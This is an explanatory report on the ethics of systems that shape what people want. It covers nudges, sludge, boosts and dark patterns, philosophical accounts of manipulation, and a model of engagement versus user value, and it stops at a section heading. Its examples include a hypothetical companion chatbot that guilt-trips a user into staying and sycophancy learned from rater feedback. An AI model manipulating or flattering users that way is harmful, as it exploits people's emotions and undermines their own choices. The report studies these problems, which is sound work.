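# The Ethics of AI Systems That Shape What People Want: Manipulation, Sludge, Nudges and Boosts

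## What are nudges, sludge, boosts and manipulation?

The ethics of AI influence is the study of how recommender systems, chat assistants and other software change what people choose, believe and want, and when such changes are legitimate. A recommender system is a program that picks which videos, posts or products each person sees. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions in conversation. Most of the vocabulary for classifying their influence comes from other fields. Behavioural scientists, who study how people make decisions, coined *nudge*, *sludge* and *boost* in debates about pensions, canteens and public policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some of the earliest sustained philosophical work on manipulation came out of medical ethics, because many ethicists hold that a patient's consent is not valid if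 a doctor manipulated her into giving it.

One example can illustrate these four terms. A woman has told a video app that she wants to stop watching at 11 p.m.

### From coercion to rational persuasion

Suppose the company behind the app wants her to stay. It could threaten to delete her saved list if she leaves before midnight, which is coercion. It could tell her that the series disappears from the catalogue tomorrow, when it will be there all year, which is deception. Or it could tell her, truthfully, that the next episode is the finale and lasts forty minutes, and leave the decision to her. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone with honest reasons and evidence that they can assess.

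Now suppose that at two minutes to eleven a message appears saying that her friends will feel abandoned if she goes. The message makes her feel guilt out of proportion to anything at stake, just as she is about to act on a decision she made earlier. It doesn't threaten her, and it may not even be false, since someone in her viewing group might be mildly disappointed. But it is manipulative. A working definition of manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that fails to respect the target's capacity to deliberate. (Philosophers dispute the definition, and a later section covers their rival accounts.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes guilt trips and warnings about friends' disapproval in its list of ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, but cautions that details can change the verdict. For example, if a friend really had stayed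 up to see the finale with her, telling her so would be giving her a reason to stay.

A scale of pressure runs from rational persuasion, which exerts none, through manipulation to coercion, which exerts the most, but deception fits it badly because a smooth lie may exert no pressure at all. The political theorist Sapir Handelman therefore adds further dimensions, one of which runs from rational persuasion to outright lying. The message about the friends would rank fairly high on pressure, and if the friends do not exist, it would also rank very high on lying.

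### Choice architecture, nudges and sludge

Much influence happens without a message. When an episode ends, a video app must start the next one, stop, or ask the viewer what to do. The designers' decision is part of the choice architecture, the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), the economist Richard Thaler recalls the idea behind *Nudge*, his 2008 book with the law professor Cass Sunstein, that improving the choice architecture can help people choose more wisely without taking away any options.

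The book defines a nudge, in a passage quoted in *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017), as a feature of the choice architecture that alters behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) counts reminders, warnings, GPS directions and default rules as nudges, but not taxes, fines or subsidies.

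In the woman's case, autoplay that switches off at eleven is a nudge. If she wants another episode, she can press play. The nudge changes the default, meaning what happens if she does nothing, which is what many people do. The best-known defaults are in pensions, where automatic enrolment raises the share of employees who join a savings plan. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff add that it does not necessarily raise the rate at which people save, so a default may change one choice without changing related ones.

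For Thaler, a conscientious designer's aim is to help people make better choices "as judged by themselves". That standard is easy to apply here, because the user has told the app what she judges better. But the 2008 definition of a nudge doesn't include this aim. Autoplay that starts the next episode after five seconds also counts as a nudge, because it changes behaviour predictably, forbids nothing and can be avoided with one tap. It steers viewers in the direction that suits the company. Since the word "nudge" describes only a method, we still have to ask whose interests a particular nudge serves.

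Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want or to get what they are owed. Suppose the app does have a setting that stops playback at eleven, but it lies five screens deep, under a heading about data use. She can still reach it, and each screen takes only a few seconds, but at the end of a long day that is enough to make her give up. If the only lasting way to turn off the five-second autoplay is also through those five screens, the autoplay is no longer easy to avoid, so it fails the last part of the definition of a nudge.

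Thaler coined the term sludge for "nudging for evil", and told Quartz in *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels* that it has two features, "friction and bad intentions". Other writers count any excessive friction as sludge, whatever the intention. This disagreement matters more when software produces friction that nobody planned. This report defines sludge as excessive friction, whether or not anyone intended it.

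### Dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience specialist, coined the term *dark pattern* in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, define dark patterns as interface choices that benefit an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into unintended and potentially harmful decisions. They used a crawler that imitated a shopper to collect text from about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping sites. Inspecting that text, they found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about one site in nine. The true number must be higher, since the crawler could not detect tricks of colour or layout and sampled only some of each site's pages.

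A dark pattern may coerce, deceive, manipulate or merely obstruct, so the term cuts across the distinctions above. Putting the stop setting five screens deep is an example of what researchers call obstruction. The message about the friends resembles confirmshaming, in which the button for declining an offer is worded to shame whoever presses it. Marshini Chetty, who worked on the shopping study and later on an experiment with Netflix viewers, calls even plain autoplay an "attention-capture dark pattern" in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*.

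What counts as a dark pattern depends on a few words in the definition. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines dark patterns as designs that covertly or overtly make people do things they would not otherwise do. Read strictly, this would include the autoplay that switches off at eleven, since she might well have gone on watching without it. Mathur and colleagues' definition is better to work with because it excludes this case by requiring that the design benefit the service and that the decision be unintended.

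### Boosts

A boost builds a person's competence to make decisions, which she can then use without further help. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff proposed boosting as an alternative to nudging. A nudge is meant to change a person's behaviour, while a boost is meant to change what she is able to do and leave her to decide whether to do it.

Boosts often teach statistical reasoning. Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, describe a clinic where 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, 80% show a certain set of symptoms, as do 10% of those without it. It is hard to work out in one's head from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. Training teaches people to imagine a hundred patients instead. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those show the symptoms. Of the 90 without sepsis, nine also show them. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47%,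 have sepsis. People who have learned this method can use it on the next test without the trainer's help.

For the woman, a boost would be practice in setting and keeping her own viewing rule. She might learn to decide before dinner how many episodes she will watch, to look for the autoplay switch in any new app, and to leave the tablet in the kitchen. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging, which means learning the tricks of choice architecture and applying them to oneself. Their example is an app called one sec, which makes its user wait a few seconds before opening any app she has listed as a distraction. After six weeks, users opened the listed apps 57% less often and reported more satisfaction with their use of social media. This is a good result for self-imposed friction but weaker evidence of a lasting competence, because the app was still interrupting users when the researchers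 measured the change.

A boost also needs her cooperation. Nobody can teach her to follow a viewing rule without her noticing, but a default may influence her for months before she thinks about it.

### Changed behaviour, changed belief, changed preference

Three months later the woman watches until half past midnight on most nights. At least three different things could have happened to her.

An update may have removed the eleven o'clock stop, so she drifts from one episode into the next as she did before. If she goes to bed once the stop is restored, only her behaviour had changed. Or she may have picked up the idea, from an article or a chat assistant, that adults need no more than five hours' sleep. If she goes back to stopping at eleven once she is corrected, a belief had changed and her behaviour followed. Or her preferences may have changed, so that even with the stop back, and knowing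 the harm the late nights do her, she now prefers another episode to another hour's sleep.

A preference here is a lasting evaluation of some options as better than others, as distinct from what a person happens to choose. A preference change is a change in that evaluation that remains after the prompt or setting that produced it is gone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. The narrower definition has the advantage that a preference change can be tested by removing the prompt or setting and checking whether the change remains.

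Researchers disagree about whether nudges can change preferences. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff treat reversibility as the distinguishing feature of a nudge, meaning that behaviour goes back to what it was once the intervention ends. If that always held, nudges would never change preferences. Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour and preference cause each other, and that people often come to like a thing after doing it. On that view, ninety nights of autoplay could leave her with a taste for late viewing that outlasts the autoplay. Stopping at eleven o'clock over the same period could equally leave her fond of early mornings, so a preference change does not prove that anyone has wronged her.

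Whether she minds is a separate question, because people also have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call meta-preferences. She may enjoy the late episodes and wish that she didn't, as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Franklin and colleagues add preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's tastes change. She might be content to have become a night owl because a friend got her interested in Korean cinema, but dismayed to learn that the same late nights were caused by a countdown timer that engineers had tuned on people like her.

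### Why clicks do not settle it

The app's records show when she pressed play and when she stopped. Economists have long treated choices as evidence of what people want, an approach called revealed preference. But her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how her habits, attention and self-control at midnight turn those wants into actions, and the app records only the behaviour. A late night could mean that she wanted to watch, or that she wanted to sleep and could not resist the next episode. A longer record of the same kind does not help, because each new night fits both explanations. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rationally she pursues them without normative assumptions.

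People do not always report their preferences honestly when asked, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Experiments can reveal more. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) combined a controlled test of autoplay's effect on how much people watch with questions about why they keep it on or turn it off. This design can separate the effect of a setting from a person's habits. To detect a change in preferences, the experimenters would also have to observe participants again after the setting was removed.

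### How companies train the two kinds of system

Engineers train recommender systems largely on records of this kind. The system learns to predict how each person will respond to each item, then ranks the items by those predictions. These responses are collectively called engagement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, measured engagement by hours viewed, plays, days with at least one play, and distinct titles. The social network X published the code for its new feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). The documentation, in xAI's *x algorithm*, describes a model that estimates the probability of each type of engagement with a post and takes a weighted sum of the estimates. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.5, and ranks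 above a post with a 40% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which scores 0.4. The score accounts for whether the reader will be glad of the post tomorrow only if someone finds a way to measure that and gives it a weight.

To build a chat assistant, engineers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then show people pairs of the model's answers and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a second model to predict what a rater would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward function, the rule that scores the assistant's answers during further training, and the engineers adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Companies vary this process, and some replace part of the human rating with ratings by another model. Where people do the rating, the score reflects what pleased them when they read the answer. If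 raters enjoy agreement or cannot check a claim, training carries those weaknesses into the assistant. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

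## When is an influence manipulative, and can a machine manipulate?

Training on engagement or on people's ratings can make a system do things nobody at the company planned. Suppose the woman with the eleven o'clock rule has two more apps on her tablet. One is a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend. When she types goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely and asks her to stay a little longer. Nobody wrote that line. It came from training that rewarded long conversations, but the product team has read it and kept it because it makes people stay. The other is a news app with an endless feed. A program tried many layouts on many users and kept whichever lengthened their visits. The winning layout had no last page, though no designer meant to make the feed hard to leave.

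Whether either app manipulates her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, groups most accounts under three ideas: manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or puts them under pressure. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, is the best-known defender of the trickery idea, though he also sets out the objections to it.

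### Getting round a person's reason

If manipulation is defined strictly as influence that bypasses the target's rational deliberation, the definition excludes almost everything that people ordinarily call manipulation. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it, often at length. The definition does fit subliminal advertising, which would be a perfect case of manipulation if it worked as films portray it. A message too brief to notice would send people to the shop for a Coke without their having weighed anything.

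Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He needs the voters to reason, because they have to infer from his quotations that he shares their values and that this is a reason to vote for him.

A defender could instead claim that manipulators either bypass reasoning or *subvert* it. This covers another of Gorin's cases, in which a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to refuse an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive. Both statements are true, but he picks the one he expects to frighten her. The revised claim doesn't cover Gorin's hardest example, however. James will inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James collects the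 most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to Jacques, intending him to kill himself, which he does. Since James didn't lie or exploit a bias, Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments.

A definition of manipulation that included every non-rational influence would be too broad. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview gives the panel almost no evidence of what she is normally like, but it would be odd to say that she manipulated them.

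### Hidden influence

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the most influential account of manipulation in the debate about technology. They define it as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The doctor's choice of statistic fits this definition because it works only while the patient doesn't notice it. Much of what happens on a screen fits too, because a user sees the layout in front of her but not the many others that were tested and rejected.

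Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month hides neither the method nor the aim. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people complain about advertisements that are obviously trying to manipulate them. If manipulation were hidden by definition, these complaints would be confused, because an attempt that people noticed would not be manipulation. They raise the same doubt about Netflix's autoplay and Facebook's newsfeed, whose purpose almost everyone now knows.

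Defenders have two replies. The first is that a person can know in the abstract that an app is influencing her but lose sight of it while she is absorbed. That is plausible for someone scrolling a feed at midnight, but it doesn't explain the teenager's case. The second is to reclassify the open cases, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) do in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They hold that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. But they also report a definition of coercion as leaving the target only one acceptable option, and the chatbot's plea is far from meeting it, because the woman can close the app and go to bed. An open plea that makes her feel bad about an acceptable option is neither persuasion nor coercion, so the reclassification doesn't cover it.

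### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's 1996 account sets standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should follow what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. He pictures these states as levers. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from the settings he believes are ideal for her. Lying is a special case in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief he thinks is false.

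The best case for this view is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello into false beliefs, groundless suspicion and unjustified jealousy. Guilt trips also fit when they make someone feel more guilt than their conduct warrants.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a counterexample about a young man called Taylor, who needs a cheap room in an expensive city and finds one in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but joins in to keep the room. His housemates seem to manipulate him, yet he understands his position exactly, and it is hard to find a faulty belief or misplaced emotion.

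Pressure accounts define manipulation by its place on the scale between rational persuasion and coercion, and they handle Taylor easily. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug to keep the doctor's goodwill. Pure misdirection remains the counterexample because it involves no pressure, but most of these writers say only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

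Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the examples but doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. Noggle's answer, in a 2025 book, is that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. It is doubtful that this covers Taylor, because if the room is worth more to him than sober evenings, drinking is in line with his better judgement.

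### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk thinks manipulators share an indifference to whether their method shows the other person any reasons, and that it is a mistake to look for an aim they all have in common. His test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person. Someone who wants to persuade would have switched, while a manipulator would have gone ahead as long as the method still worked.

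The test deals well with a counterexample to the trickery account. A politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because she has found that these arguments win votes. The voters end up with true beliefs, held for good reasons. On Klenk's view, she still manipulates them, because she would have used a jingle instead if it had won more votes.

His formal definition adds a second condition, that the chosen method must in fact reveal reasons, and an influence that fails either condition counts as manipulative. Taken literally, this would make a sincere teacher manipulative if her explanation confused the class, which fits poorly with his claim that manipulation lies in how the influencer chooses. The first condition alone expresses the idea better.

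Even so, the account is broad. The interview suit now counts as manipulative, since the candidate chose it for its effect. Klenk accepts that lovers and the parents of small children manipulate all the time, and says much of it is harmless. Anyone who uses "manipulative" as a criticism will find that hard to accept.

In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) says that no single definition exists and offers a working definition of manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This is close to the definition used in this report and covers both trickery and covert influence. Its weak point is the word "respect". James gave Jacques all the material he could want for reflection. If James failed to respect Jacques's capacity to reflect, it was because of what he was using it for, and the definition leaves open whether that counts.

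### The accounts applied to the two apps

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the definitions. They turn on what each account looks at.

| Account | Chatbot that pleads at goodbye | Endless feed that nobody meant to be hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No. She reads the plea and thinks about it. | Yes, to the extent that the next post arrives before she has considered leaving. |
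| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No for the plea itself, which is in plain view. Yes if the reason the team kept it is what has to be hidden. | The selection of the layout is hidden from her, but these authors also require intent, and there was none. |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes, if the team thinks her guilt is unwarranted and wants her to feel it anyway. | No. Nobody tried to lead her astray. |
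| Pressure | Yes, mildly. Leaving now costs her some guilt. | No. Leaving costs her nothing. |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes. The team kept the line because it works. | Yes, if setting up the program counts as choosing a method. Nobody asked whether the layouts showed her any reason to stay. |
| Failure to respect reflective choice (Sunstein) | Yes. The plea plays on guilt as she acts on a decision. | Probably, since the layout removes the pause in which she might reflect. Unclear if disrespect needs someone who shows it. |

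Only two accounts don't count the chatbot as manipulative, and both have trouble with guilt trips in general. Accounts based on what happens in the user's mind can also count the feed as manipulative, but accounts that require a manipulator with a purpose can't, because no one behind the feed has the required purpose. Klenk's account avoids this problem because it requires only carelessness, which a company can show without having thought about the matter at all.

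A few philosophers think the search for a definition of manipulation is hopeless. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of certain features it has, such as working on the target's psychology, exploiting their vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and departing from what people expect in the situation. On this view, there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence, and the feed is a less central case than the chatbot.

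### Does manipulation need an intention?

It would be strange to apologize by saying "I'm so sorry I manipulated you, I didn't mean to." This example, which Jongepier and Klenk take from the philosopher Marcia Baron, suggests that manipulation involves some intention. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a weak requirement, that a manipulator must be the kind of being that can have intentions, from a strong one, that it must have an intention with a particular content. Noggle's 1996 account includes the strong requirement. The program that chose the feed's layout seems to fail even the weak one.

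Human cases already cast doubt on the strong demand. Baron herself requires only that the manipulator aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Plausibly, Joan is being manipulative without consciously wanting to make anyone feel guilty. But she still has some kind of motive, and no one can say that of a program that compares visit lengths.

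The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. One is to drop intention from the definition of manipulation. Another is to keep it and conclude that the feed manipulates nobody. A third is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". A fourth, Klenk's, is to look for a lack of concern, either in how the system operates or in the people who built it.

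### Werner's case against the influencer's standard

Noggle measured manipulation by the influencer's own ideals because he saw problems with the other two standards he considered. An objective standard seemed doubtful, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. If the standard were the target's own ideals, an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her.

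*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) gives two counterexamples to Noggle's test. In the first, a racist school principal speaks to a student from an oppressed group in a way meant to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. He sincerely believes that fear and submission are the ideal state for her. By Noggle's test he isn't manipulating her, because he is moving her towards what he thinks she should be. In the second, a man called Egon believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. By the same test, he isn't manipulating people when he lies to them and flatters them for his own ends, but he is when he treats someone honestly against his own interest, because he believes he is leading her astray.

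Werner's newer objection concerns people who want to behave well. Noggle conceded that outsiders would find it hard to detect manipulation on his account, and hoped that influencers would examine their own motives. But influencers have to apply their own ideals while judging what is good for another person, whose needs and values may differ. An influencer who imagines herself in the other's place but keeps her own values has hardly considered the other person, while one who takes on all of the other's values is no longer applying her own standard. The account gives her no way to decide how far to adopt the other's values.

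A company can resemble Egon without any malice. If the team behind the chatbot sincerely believes that an hour with the app does people more good than an hour's sleep, the plea is not manipulative on Noggle's test. The more firmly the team believes in its product, the safer it is from the charge, which is a good reason not to use the test as a rule for companies. Noggle suggested in 2018 that objective criteria might suit public policy better, with the influencer's standard kept for judging individuals. Werner replies that this risks giving the word "manipulation" two unconnected uses.

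Objective standards have a problem of their own, because they can invite condescension. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative, the critic Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the choices of people poorer than themselves. Similarly, someone who would never spend an evening with a chatbot may be too quick to see those who do as its victims. Werner finds none of the three standards convincing alone and leans towards combining them, though this would make the theory more complicated.

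### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues, approaching the problem from machine learning, ask how an AI system might come to manipulate people without anyone intending it to. They set aside cases where people use AI to manipulate others. They offer four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary, rather than a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. Engineers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows running from the system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to the reward. For a feed, one arrow runs from today's choice of posts to the user's state of mind, and another from her state of mind to tomorrow's clicks. If training adds up rewards over many days, a path leads from decision to reward through the user, and changing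 her can raise the reward. The time span matters because no feed can get someone addicted with a single post. The system's power over people also matters, because trying to change someone it cannot affect would not raise its reward.

A system may have an incentive but never act on it, for lack of data or training, so Carroll and colleagues add *intent*. Under their definition, which makes no claim about consciousness, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Hal Ashton, a co-author of the paper, has proposed conditions modelled on criminal law. The system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. The program behind the feed had alternative layouts, observed how long people stayed, and scored higher by its own measure when they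 stayed longer. It kept the layouts that had scored well, probably without foreseeing their effects.

The chatbot is harder to judge, because researchers cannot easily interpret the internal numbers that hold whatever a language model has learned about how people react to guilt. An indirect test could draw on Zachary Kenton and colleagues' description of agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose engineers trained the chatbot on simulated users who leave sooner when it pleads. If it stopped pleading and began ending its messages on cliffhangers, that would be some evidence that the pleas had been a means to longer conversations rather than a phrase picked up from novels.

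*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure this, because she may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt her to say yes. Assessing *harm* requires a comparison with how she would have fared otherwise, and choosing that comparison involves value judgements, which later sections discuss.

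None of the four is enough to define manipulation by itself. A system with random settings could in principle say something manipulative by chance, without any incentive to do so. A definition that left out intent would count a harmful trick that a system tried once while exploring and never repeated. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is supposed to change what the pupil believes, so it would wrongly count as manipulative if we ignored harm and treated all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed.

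Carroll and colleagues conclude that people should take precautions against manipulation even without an agreed definition or a reliable way to measure it. That seems right, and some of the axes are more useful for this than others. Engineers can examine a system's incentives before anyone uses it. Intent is the axis that philosophers have argued over most and that engineers are least able to measure.

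### Who is responsible

Carroll and colleagues say emphatically that attributing intent to a system doesn't excuse its designers, who remain responsible for safety even as their systems become less predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar option, under which an algorithm counts as manipulative when its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

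The argument is strongest for the deployer, the company that puts the system in front of users, which may not be the company that built the underlying model. The deployer decides what to reward or which model to buy, sees how long people stay, and can quickly withdraw a feature. In the first week, perhaps nobody at the news company knew that the new layout kept people up at night. After a year of complaints and charts, the company is choosing to keep the layout, even if no designer intended that effect at the start.

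A practical objection is that firms which tailor their marketing to each person produce so many versions that they may be unable to monitor them all, or even to recover them later, as the legal scholar Lauren Willis points out in work cited by Carroll and colleagues. That may excuse a company for a particular message, but it's a poor excuse for the overall practice, because the company chose to send out more than it could check. Baron's recklessness and Klenk's carelessness both describe that choice well, and neither requires anyone to have intended a harm such as a user's lost sleep.

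Holding the deployer responsible makes the question of whether the machine "really" manipulates less pressing, though it doesn't settle it. The woman's evening went the same way whether or not the software had anything like a purpose, and people with complaints need someone who can answer them.

### Listing the concerns without a definition

Anne Barnhill has argued that applied ethics can often skip defining manipulation. She considers it more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation, and then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. The SHAPE framework, which Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, Benedikt Brückner and Luke Thorburn published in 2023, takes a similar approach to algorithms. It lists reasons why an influence may be unethical under five headings: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. Exogeneity is the concern that an influence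 comes from outside the person or group it affects.

With such a list, a team can assess each concern about the two apps separately rather than give a yes-or-no answer. The chatbot's plea involves little secrecy, but it raises concerns about agency, and about harm if she is lonely and loses sleep. Secrecy matters more for the feed, because she cannot see what the layout was selected for, and privacy is also a concern if the program used her browsing record. The team could act on any of these concerns without deciding whether to call either app manipulative. But the list doesn't settle how much of a concern is too much, since a friend's good advice also comes from outside and a surprise party is also secret. To weigh the items, a designer still needs some view of what makes manipulation wrong.

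### Why manipulation is wrong, and when it is not

Some people would define manipulation as wrongful. Allen Wood objects that the word could then no longer tell us why an influence is wrong. Saying that social media are wrong because they are manipulative, for example, would explain nothing.

On the welfarist view, manipulation is wrong because it reduces people's well-being. It often does. A manipulated person may pay too much, stay with an abuser or sit at a slot machine all night. But few philosophers, if any, hold that harm fully explains the wrong. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her feelings to stop her. The friend has helped her, but it still seems that an honest way of helping would have been better, if there was one, and harm cannot explain why.

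Many people would say that the friend interfered with her autonomy, her capacity to run her own life. But he was also holding her to a decision she had made freely, so one can say that he undermined her autonomy for an evening and protected it in the long run. Sarah Buss doubts the link between manipulation and loss of autonomy. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their target, and that much manipulation, for instance in courtship, is benign or even valuable.

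Kantian accounts hold that manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the other person. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it influences the target. The usual worry is that this view permits only unemotional argument and rules out appeals to feeling that nobody minds. Massimo Renzo's version avoids this by holding that the manipulator uses the other person's ability to act for reasons to carry out his own plan, rather than disabling that ability. Renzo applies this to well-meant manipulation too, since someone who tricks a person into reaching her own goal has still imposed it on her, when she should have been free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

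This explains better than harm does why the chatbot's plea is objectionable even on a night when she had nothing to get up for. It fits the feed less well, because she had no plan for her reasoning to serve. The objection to the feed rests more on the welfarist ground, so a company that wants to know how serious its case is will have to find out how its users fare.

Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. Her critics ask whether every wrongful case infringes such a right, and whether there is independent reason to believe in the rights her argument requires.

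Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is always wrong all things considered. If an interrogator can play on a terrorist's emotions to find out where she has hidden a bomb, most people would want him to. Baron holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that it lapses completely in some settings, as when an actor works on an audience's feelings or a footballer feints to deceive a defender. Where the presumption stands, manipulation is wrong to a degree, but a serious enough reason can outweigh it. Cohen rejects the presumption. He counts the many small, non-rational ways people put each other at ease as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Their disagreement is partly about how broadly to define manipulation, since someone with a narrower definition can approve of the same behavior and call it tact.

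Under Baron's scheme, whether the chatbot's plea is wrong depends on what the woman came for. If she signed up for an interactive drama and chose a clinging character, the plea is part of the play, and there may be nothing wrong with it. If she came for company, the plea is still presumed wrong, and longer sessions are not the kind of reason that outweighs that presumption.

Suppose instead that at eleven the chatbot tells her it will feel let down if she breaks her rule again, and she feels guilty and goes to bed. This resembles the case of the friend who stopped the woman from going back to her partner. The plea supports a decision she made herself and probably does her good. But a plain reminder that it is eleven would have respected her more, and the company would have to show that it had tried one.

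## What have recommender systems done to their users' preferences?

Training on engagement can reward a system for changing its users, but only studies of real people can show whether any system has done so. Researchers have often measured how feeds affect behaviour, and sometimes how they affect opinions, but have hardly ever tested for a lasting change in preferences. Their clearest finding about preferences is that the time people spend on an app is an unreliable measure of what they want.

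### How a longer session can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

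Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self has lost interest. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
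- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v−W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1−p) items on average, and she loses W on each. The expected session is therefore 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p) items long, and its net value to the reflective self is (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

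Suppose that for the woman with the eleven o'clock rule, v is 2 and W is 1.

| What the app shows her | q | p | Videos per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Videos that interest her for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The last two rows look the same to the company because she watches eight videos in both. If the company keeps raising p, her sessions get longer until p passes about 0.83. Beyond that point, visiting leaves her worse off than staying away, so she stops opening the app. This pattern in the model matches that of heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

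Moreish content isn't always bad for her. If the more gripping videos are also better, so that v rises to 2.4 as p rises to 0.5, she watches six videos and the session is worth 6.

In the model, the reflective self's wishes count as the person's real preferences, which is a value judgement. Both selves' tastes stay fixed, so the model explains how a well-meaning platform could misread what people want even if no preferences change.

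### What Twitter users said they wanted

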